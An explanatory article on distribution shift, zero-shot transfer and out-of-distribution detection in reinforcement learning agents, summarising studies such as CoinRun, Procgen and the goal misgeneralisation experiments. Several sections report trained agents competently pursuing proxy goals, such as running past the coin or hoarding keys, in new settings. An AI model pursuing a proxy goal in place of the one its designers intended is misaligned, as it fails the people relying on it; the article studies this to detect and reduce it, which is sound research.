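# Out-of-distribution detection and zero-shot transfer in reinforcement learning agents

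## Reinforcement learning agents and zero-shot transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers train most agents on a limited set of scenarios, such as the levels of a game or the layouts of a simulated room. Once in use, the agent will meet scenarios outside that set. Zero-shot transfer means performing well in those scenarios with no further training. Out-of-distribution detection addresses the same problem with a detector, built into the agent or running beside it, that continually checks whether the current situation differs from those in training. When it does, a person or a simpler controller can step in.

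For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers had little occasion to study out-of-distribution detection or zero-shot transfer, because the field's standard benchmarks, the Atari games and the simulated bodies of the MuJoCo physics engine, scored agents on exactly the environment in which they had trained. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that this practice led to policies that do badly after slight changes to the environment and often fail when only the random seed for the starting position is new.

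### A kitchen with an apple in the fridge

A very small text game can illustrate the basic parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The environment is a kitchen with a table and a closed fridge. The apple is always in the fridge, next to a pear. Each episode (one play of the game) starts with a short text with an instruction to take the apple and a description of the room. The agent replies with one of four commands, "open fridge", "take apple from fridge", "take pear from fridge" or "take apple from table". Taking the apple earns 1 point. The episode ends when the agent holds a fruit or has used three commands.

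The state is the full condition of the kitchen at one moment: whether the door is open, where each fruit lies, what the agent holds. The observation is whatever part of the state reaches the agent. Here that is the text on the screen, which leaves out the contents of the fridge while the door is shut. An action is a command, and the reward is the number that the environment returns after it, 0 or 1. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

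G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each action, given the current observation or the whole history so far. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards when the agent follows the policy. Suppose the agent opens the fridge, for a reward of 0, and then takes the apple, for a reward of 1. Without discounting, the return is 1. With γ = 0.9, the initial state has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the state with the door open has value 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. In modern agents, this means adjusting the weights of a neural network.

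An agent that has played only this game may then meet one of four variants:

- The table kitchen. The apple lies on the table, and the room description includes the line "An apple is on the table."
- The reworded kitchen. The description uses other words ("a refrigerator, shut, beside a table"), and everything else is as before.
- The sticky-door kitchen. The fridge door sticks, so the agent must enter "open fridge" twice before it opens.
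- The pear kitchen. The instruction asks for a pear, and only the pear earns the point.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to sort such changes. They write the probability of one step of interaction as a product of five factors,

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

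where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A shift occurs when the process behind at least one factor changes. The table kitchen changes p(s) at the start of the episode; the rule that turns a state into text is the old one, and the text differs only because the state does. The reworded kitchen changes p(o | s). This is an observation shift, in which the agent perceives something different while the kitchen works as before. The sticky door changes p(s′ | s, a), which makes it a dynamics shift: the same command in the same state has a new result. The pear kitchen changes p(r | s, a, s′). As for p(a | s, o), it would change if an engineer ran the trained network at lower numerical precision, and none of the four kitchens touches it.

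The classification depends on what counts as part of the state. If the state includes the instruction, and the reward rule is "one point for the fruit in the instruction", then the pear kitchen has the old reward rule and a new starting state. The same ambiguity arises in visual tasks. Wibowo and colleagues treat a repainted object as a change in the starting state, whereas Kirk and colleagues treat colour changes as changes in the observation function.

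An agent's performance under one kind of change is poor evidence of its performance under another. Wibowo and colleagues compared published scores from the visual benchmark RL-ViGen for a simulated robotic hand. Agents trained with a method called PIE-G succeeded in about 86% of training episodes, 60% after a severe change of colours and 16% after a severe change of camera view. Agents trained with a rival method, SGQN, showed the reverse pattern, succeeding in about 89% of training episodes, 32% under the new colours and 51% under the new camera view. Wibowo and colleagues digitised the training figures from learning curves, so the size of each drop is approximate, but an error of a few percentage points would not remove the reversal.

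### Contexts and the generalisation gap

A Markov decision process is a single decision problem, defined by its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and starting distribution, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of such problems, indexed by a context c. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the idea for problems whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden static parameter. Its example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device.

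Kirk and colleagues use a later version, the tuple

M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′ | c), p(c)).

S′ is the set of underlying states, A the set of actions, O the set of observations and C the set of contexts. R is the reward function, T is the transition function, and φ maps a state and a context to an observation. The last two entries are the distribution over starting states given a context (s′ here means an underlying state, not the next state) and the distribution over contexts. A full state pairs an underlying state with a context, and the context stays fixed during an episode. For the kitchen, a context could be a list with four entries: the apple's location, the wording of the description, the number of pulls needed to open the door, and the fruit that earns the point. The original game is then (fridge, old wording, 1, apple) and the table kitchen is (table, old wording, 1, apple).

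The definition doesn't specify whether the agent can observe the context, which can greatly affect how well it performs. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy case in which context and action are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 exactly when they differ. An agent that can't observe the context can only guess. In the table kitchen, the opening text mentions the apple on the table before the agent acts, so an agent that goes to the fridge has failed to use information it had. But an agent facing the sticky door can't tell that it is sticky until the first pull. Biedenkapp also objects to the requirement that contexts stay fixed, since some conditions, such as a robot's battery charge, change within an episode as a result of the agent's own behaviour.

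Now choose a training set C_train and a test set C_test from the contexts in C, and let R(π, C_train) be the average return of policy π over contexts drawn from the training set in proportion to p(c). R(π, C_test) is the same average over the test set. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

Suppose the training set contains only the original kitchen and the test set contains the four variants, all equally likely. Three simple policies can be compared by their undiscounted returns. The fixed script ignores the text and alternates between "open fridge" and "take apple from fridge". The door checker enters "open fridge" while the text describes the door as closed or shut, and "take apple from fridge" afterwards. The third policy always enters "open fridge".

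| Policy | Original | Table | Reworded | Sticky door | Pear | Test average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Door checker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only "open fridge" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fixed script and the door checker both have a perfect training return, and only the sticky door distinguishes them. Both bring back an apple when instructed to fetch a pear. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. The fixed script passes in the reworded kitchen only because it never used the description.

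Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy that fails everywhere has a gap of zero, as the bottom row of the table shows. The gap is also misleading when the test scenarios are easier than the training ones, or when their rewards are on another scale. They therefore recommend test return as the main measure. They recommend the gap only for breaking ties and for users who care more about deployment performance being similar to training performance than about it being as high as possible.

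Neither number shows where the agent goes wrong. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) make a similar complaint about the current practice of running agents on many unseen environments and counting successes, which they say is resource-intensive and does not identify the faulty step. They use demonstrations from a few tasks of a family to train a function that assigns a number to each state. The number has to stay non-negative and fall at every step until the agent reaches the goal, fall again from one task to the next, and be negative at unsafe states. They then run a new agent on unseen tasks and count the steps that break these conditions. In their experiments, agents with fewer violations solved more of the test tasks. The method assumes deterministic dynamics and tasks that differ in a regular progression,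 such as a start and a goal that both move one unit to the left each time. It is hard to see how it would handle a change as abrupt as the pear.

### What "zero-shot" rules out

Kirk and colleagues define a zero-shot policy transfer problem by a contextual Markov decision process, its sets of training and test contexts, and a budget of training experience. The learning algorithm may interact with the training contexts until the budget runs out. The resulting policy's score is its average return in the test contexts. Their definition lets the two sets overlap, but *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter version in which the sets share no contexts.

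Fine-tuning does not count as zero-shot transfer because it updates the agent's weights with experience from the new scenario. Given enough episodes in the table kitchen, even the most rigid agent would probably try "take apple from table" by chance and learn to prefer it. Its success would then reflect how fast it learns. Kirk and colleagues give two practical reasons for caring about the zero-shot score. Many agents learn too slowly or too dangerously to be trained in the real world, and where inspectors must audit a policy before use, every update requires a new audit.

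An agent with a memory can adapt within an episode, changing its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. In the sticky-door kitchen, it might pull once, receive the text that the door has not moved, and pull again. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot if it happens within a single episode. Wibowo and colleagues class the use of interaction history to learn task-specific behaviour as adaptation, even with frozen weights. The disagreement is only about classification, but it affects comparisons because an agent with memory can probe the new scenario in a way that a memoryless agent cannot, and results for both may be called zero-shot transfer.

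The phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" usually names another problem altogether. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define it over a family of decision problems that share their states, actions and dynamics and differ only in the reward function. The agent trains without any reward that hints at the later tasks. At test time it receives a reward function and has to produce a good policy from what it has already learned, without fine-tuning or planning. One route goes through the successor representation M(s, s⁺), the discounted number of visits to a state s⁺ that follow when a given policy starts in s. The value of that policy under any reward function r is then a weighted sum,

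V(s) = Σ M(s, s⁺) · r(s⁺),

with the sum running over all states s⁺. An agent that had stored M for a policy ending with the apple and for another ending with the pear could take in a reward function that is 1 for holding the pear and 0 elsewhere, work out both sums, and follow the pear policy at once.

This line of work assumes a reward function that is fully specified at test time, as *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) makes explicit. The agent in the pear kitchen has only an instruction with one changed word, and it has to connect that word with the reward by itself. Some researchers use the phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" more broadly. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, applies it to any new task or domain that an agent meets without practice, and his experiments include simulated bodies with altered mass and damping. *Zero-Shot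 Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) also extends it to changed dynamics. Because usage varies, it is safest to check what differs between training and test.

### How far a scenario lies from training

Unseen scenarios can differ from the training scenarios to varying degrees. In the mildest case, both come from the same distribution. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games from OpenAI, a program generates each level from a random seed. The agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels, commonly for 25 million steps, and the test draws on all levels. This resembles testing a classifier on held-out data, and it is still hard. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy typically overfits to a small number of training environments, with training return far above test return, even when those environments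 come from the test distribution.

Seeds have no structure, so a researcher can't tell from a failure on seed 7,041 which feature of the level was new. Kirk and colleagues therefore prefer environments in which the researcher can also set individual factors by hand, and for these environments they distinguish interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation. In their example, training either varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation because the agent's training covered that combination. A test with both factors at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation because both values occurred in training, but never together. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation.

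In the kitchen example, an agent trained on doors that need one pull or three would interpolate on a door that needs two and extrapolate on a door that needs five. An agent that had seen the apple on the table under the old wording and in the fridge under the new wording would face a new combination if the apple were on the table under the new wording. The apple's possible locations have no order, since nothing lies between a fridge and a table, so a location that never occurred in training always requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation along such unordered factors as the most difficult case, followed by extrapolation along ordered factors, and rank interpolation along ordered factors as probably the easiest.

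By this standard, an agent trained only on the original kitchen faces extrapolation in all four variants, which is a harsh test. According to Kirk and colleagues, benchmarks that train on a single context mostly limit themselves to visual changes for this reason, and there is no reason to expect standard methods to produce correct behaviour at values wholly outside training. It would be odd to blame the learning algorithm when the agent brings an apple in the pear kitchen, because the instruction never varied in training and so never affected the reward. The failure would be more interesting if the agent had trained with several fruits in the instruction and still brought an apple.

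An agent can extrapolate if the problem has the right structure and the agent's representation matches it. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on an agent's performance when the training and test starting states do not overlap. In its main example, an agent crosses an infinite grid towards a goal. The agent's model does not depend on its position or its distance from the goal, so a journey longer than any in training presents the model with nothing new. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) empirically studies driving unfamiliar vehicles. It holds out a set of contexts as out of distribution. The aim is one policy with high return on both the held-out and training contexts.

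Researchers have tested some kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Changing how a simulated world looks takes less work than changing its physics. Published results therefore provide more evidence about transfer to new starting states and observations than to new dynamics and rewards.

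### Detectors and their error rates

An out-of-distribution detector gives each step of an episode an anomaly score, meant to be high in situations unlike those of training, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers disagree about what should count as out of distribution for an agent. In the table kitchen, the reworded kitchen and the pear kitchen, the opening text differs from training, so a detector that scores this text could detect the change. In the sticky-door kitchen, all the text matches training until the agent first pulls the door, so the detector can't detect the change before then.

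Wibowo and colleagues describe a purer case of the same problem. At first, the agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and an accurate camera shows which side it is on. Later, it starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, but the camera image is mirrored, so it still shows the agent starting on the left 70% of the time. The initial state distribution and the observation function have both changed, but the distribution of initial observations has not, so the change can be detected only once the agent moves.

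Three metrics measure how well a detector separates anomalous steps from normal ones. The true-positive rate is the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that it flags. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the detection threshold varies. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

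Suppose four normal steps score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four anomalous steps score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The anomalous step has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one normal and one anomalous step, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector catches three of the anomalous steps and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four but raises two false alarms. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it summarises performance across all thresholds, so whoever deploys the detector still has to choose a threshold.

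## How agents come to repeat a familiar solution

A detector is most useful when an agent keeps using a solution that no longer works. Agents do this for several reasons, which can produce behaviour that looks the same from outside. The kitchen game from the previous section can illustrate these reasons. Suppose the screen also shows how many commands have been used so far, and that three agents all score 1 in the original kitchen.

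Two of them are the fixed script and the door checker from before. The fixed script ignores the screen and replays a memorised sequence of actions. The door checker pulls until the door opens, competently pursuing the proxy goal of getting at the fridge's contents. The third, the counter reader, relies on an irrelevant cue in the observation. It enters "open fridge" when the counter shows 0 and "take apple from fridge" when the counter shows 1.

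| Agent | Original | Apple on the table | Sticky door | Counter stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counter reader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door checker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three fail when the apple lies on the table, so that test doesn't distinguish them. The sticky door identifies the door checker, the only one that responds to the state of the door. The broken counter identifies the counter reader, which keeps trying to take the apple through a closed door. Trained neural networks rarely match a single row this closely, and most published experiments include only one test of this kind.

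### Memorised levels

An agent that has memorised solutions to its training levels should score lower on new levels from the same generator. The drop should shrink as the number of training levels grows, because a long list of solutions is harder to store than a general skill. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a platform game they wrote at OpenAI for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle on the way kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward.

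Each agent trained on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on a practically unlimited supply. Training lasted 256 million steps per agent, and the whole experiment ran with five random seeds. Each agent then played 10,000 scored episodes without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two image-processing networks, the small Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
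|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had practised on and failed a third of the new ones. With 4,000, the deeper network did nearly as well on new levels as on practised ones. The number of levels needed depends heavily on the game. In a maze game from the same study, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and they did equally well on both only when trained on about 128,000 mazes.

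These agents solved two-thirds of the CoinRun levels they had never seen, which would be unlikely if they had memorised only button presses. They had therefore learned some general skill along with whatever they memorised. The gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen levels shows that part of what they learned applied only to the training levels, but it doesn't show which part.

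*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain point, training scores in many games also rose as the training set grew. The team attributes this to a natural progression from easy to hard levels in large sets, which lets skills learned on some levels help with others.

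The same study includes a more direct test for memorisation. In every episode, the agent played the same levels in the same order, moving to the next level if it succeeded and ending the episode if it failed. This resembles training on an Atari game. Agents became competent on the first several levels of most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues then chose the levels at random, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the games' levels in general.

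Even these agents may have used the picture to recognise which level they were on. An experimenter can detect an agent that ignores the picture altogether by forcing it off its usual path, for example by moving its starting point or overriding some of its actions. In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training. This improved scores on new levels more than any of the four standard remedies they took from supervised learning, such as dropout and data augmentation. The result fits the memorisation account, because a stored sequence of button presses fails once a random action has put the character in the wrong place. But they obtained a similar gain by rewarding the policy for making less predictable choices, and they cite earlier maze experiments in which random actions often failed to prevent memorisation.

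The problem persisted after these early studies. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that leading algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) still leave significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 Procgen games. Most of the experiments in this section use PPO.

### Irrelevant cues

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that come to depend on parts of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. Its opening example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with 47 training levels, 11 test levels and a reward for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner. The game is deterministic, so during training the timer correlates with the character's progress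 through the level.

Two further experiments support this reading of the maps. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. And when Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Seeing the scoreboard during training therefore made agents worse on new levels. But covering it raised scores by only about 10%, so most of the failure on new levels must have other causes. The maps also picked out clouds and background textures, which scroll backwards as the character runs forwards.

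An agent that sees only the scoreboard comes close to memorisation, because it has to store what to do at each reading of the timer. Unlike an agent that plays a fixed sequence of button presses, however, it goes wrong if the timer display changes while the level stays the same.

To study such cues in isolation, Song and colleagues keep the dynamics fixed and vary only the observation, according to

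φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here s is the underlying state and θ is the level. The function f, which is the same on every level, extracts the features that matter. The function g_θ produces decoration that depends on the state differently on each level, and h combines the two into one observation. Since only g_θ changes between levels, any gap between training and test scores must come from the decoration.

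A version with single numbers shows how the cue gets into the policy. Let the correct action equal the state s. The agent sees s itself and also a second number, θs, where θ is +1 on some levels and −1 on others. Its policy has two adjustable weights:

a = k₁s + k₂θs.

On a single training level with θ = +1, any weights that satisfy k₁ + k₂ = 1 give perfect actions. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in small steps, raises them equally until each reaches ½. On a new level with θ = −1, the action is ½s − ½s = 0 in every state. If the agent trains on both levels, its weights must also satisfy k₁ − k₂ = 1. Only k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0 meet both conditions, so the agent learns to ignore the cue.

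Song and colleagues similarly prove that, in a one-step control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, gradient descent cannot remove the contribution of irrelevant features, so a generalisation gap must appear. In experiments with a many-step version, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. Adding linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though these layers don't increase the range of policies the network can express.

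They also ran a pure memorisation test, in which the agent saw only the decoration and so had to learn each level separately. In one version, the Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, the IMPALA network could memorise 2 but not 5, and an enlarged IMPALA network could not memorise even 2. The enlarged network has the most parameters of the three and generalises best in CoinRun. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it will memorise.

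*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes reliance on misleading signals, such as decoration, from overfitting to the part of the dynamics that the agent happened to explore. If changing the decoration lowers the score while the dynamics stay the same, the agent depended on the decoration.

### Proxy goals in games

Training on more levels helps prevent an agent from memorising solutions or relying on cues that vary between levels, but it doesn't help when a feature is the same on every level. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so even with unlimited levels it would be unclear whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end.

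In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. They trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels, ten times the largest number that the Procgen study had found necessary to close the gap between training and test performance. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. At test time, they placed it at a random reachable location. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

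An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, which it could only do by chance. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level skipped a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them, but too little to divert them reliably.

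The team then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a fraction of the levels. With just 2% of levels randomised, agents missed the coin far less often at test time, and higher percentages helped further. The result is encouraging for anyone who knows which feature to vary. But 2% of a 100,000-level training set is still 2,000 levels, and the team varied the coin's position because they already suspected it was the problem.

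In a maze game, the agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the mouse passed it by and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random positions inside a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This tempers the 2% result, because agents relied on the proxy even when the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

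In a second maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random locations, so position offered no advantage. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the line). It occasionally got stuck in a corner. The training reward doesn't determine which object is correct, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

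In the fourth environment, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collection was easier to learn because the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

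The trained agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of the current state. During training, the critic's estimates guide changes to the actor, yet in CoinRun the two learned different proxies. The critic gave high values to images from the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference (n = 950). Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor something like "move right". Correcting the critic might therefore leave the actor's behaviour unchanged.

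### Capability failure and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also fail in an unfamiliar scenario because its skills break down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both kinds of failure in a single agent. In a simulated 3D landscape, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past reward. This goal misgeneralisation lowered the score more than the capability failure did. An agent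 that stands still or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1 point, while the follower ended well below zero.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation by Langosco and colleagues compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions in an episode. The first explanation is that τ comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R. The second is that it comes from a device d, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

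p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The sum p_agt is the agent mixture and p_dev is the device mixture. The weights η_agt and η_dev are priors, which measure how plausible each reward function or device is before the behaviour is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Bayes' rule then gives each goal R that the policy might be pursuing a probability proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

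Langosco and colleagues did this calculation for a 20-by-20 gridworld. Every accessible square was an equally plausible candidate goal. Each candidate device selected one of four moves based only on the type of square directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). The researchers wrote rules to generate four kinds of trajectory and computed the probability of each under both mixtures. In the table, a lower negative log probability means the mixture predicts the trajectory better.

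| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one path and wanders at random off it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralisation and the third is a capability failure caused by memorisation, and the definition separates them correctly. Because the researchers scripted the trajectories to be clear examples, this is a check that the definition works as intended, and it gives little evidence of how well the definition would work on the messier behaviour of a trained network.

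Langosco and colleagues also name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended reward in training but not in the test. Without diverse training, the agent tends to memorise action sequences and act incompetently in the test. Adding levels to prevent memorisation therefore also produces the skills that let an agent pursue a wrong goal. The two conditions are not sufficient, because an agent may still learn the intended goal. They expect the agent to learn the proxy instead when the proxy is easier for the network to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

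Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. It also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the right behaviour. An agent that pursues a proxy but could not have done the intended task therefore counts as a capability failure, whereas it would count as goal misgeneralisation under the definition by Langosco and colleagues.

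### Whether moving right is a goal

In the simplest case, the definition by Langosco and colleagues supports the objection that "goal" is too strong a word for a policy that merely moves right. Suppose a policy starts at the left end of a bare corridor of 20 squares, facing right, and takes 19 steps to the right. A quarter of the gridworld devices move right whenever the square ahead is empty, so a quarter of the device prior predicts this walk. If every square is an equally plausible goal, only a twentieth of the agent prior predicts the whole walk, because only the goal at the far end does. The matching device and the matching agent fit the individual steps equally well, so the device mixture is about five times as probable as the agent mixture, and the policy does not count as goal-directed.

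In the maze task, by contrast, the way to the upper right corner often leads down or left and differs from one maze to the next, so an agent that considered only the next square would get lost. Describing the agent as heading for that corner by a short path predicts its whole route. CoinRun falls between the corridor and the maze, since the agent has to time its jumps but always travels in the same direction. The permeable wall even favours the objection, because an agent that runs on past the spot where the coin used to be behaves more as if it had a preferred direction than a destination.

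Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only for the gridworld. They acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The result also depends on which devices are allowed. Any policy maps observations to actions, so a device prior that gave enough weight to networks like the trained one could explain almost any behaviour as that of a device. Calling the CoinRun agent goal-directed is therefore an informal judgement based on how much skill it retained.

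That judgement is weaker than the word "goal" suggests. Langosco and colleagues use the word for goal-directed behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an inner representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. The objection is a good reason not to infer from CoinRun that the network represents the right-hand end of the level, but the behavioural result still holds. We can predict what the agent will do among obstacles it has never met by assuming that it is heading for the end of the level, and we would often be wrong if we assumed it was heading for the coin.

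### Shields and apples

In Monster Gridworld, one of the examples Shah and colleagues built, position plays no part. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed every monster, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It had been rewarded for apples but never for shields, so its training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But a policy that always favours shields does well in short episodes, so training did little to correct it.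 The agent still ate some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the pure proxy. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the monster-free phase, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

Here the agent's own success created the unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in an agent that learned continuously and earned points for chopping trees. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. They also report a case without reinforcement learning, in which they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples where it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although the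 sum had no unknowns.

### Later replications

The 2022 experiments established that goal misgeneralisation occurs in trained agents, and later work has tested how far the original interpretations hold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a way of choosing training levels, uses key counts to check whether agents get low reward in Keys and Chests simply because they can't cope with the new mazes. The test mazes have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. The counts suggested that agents with low reward still had the skills to pursue the proxy goal of collecting keys.

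The preference for the yellow gem involves more than favouring colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the original game shrinks its images before the agent sees them, which made the line invisible about half of the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, trained over 1,000 agents and ran more than 10 million test episodes. Most agents still went for the yellow gem over a red line and kept their navigation skills. When the line was green, many agents chose the line.

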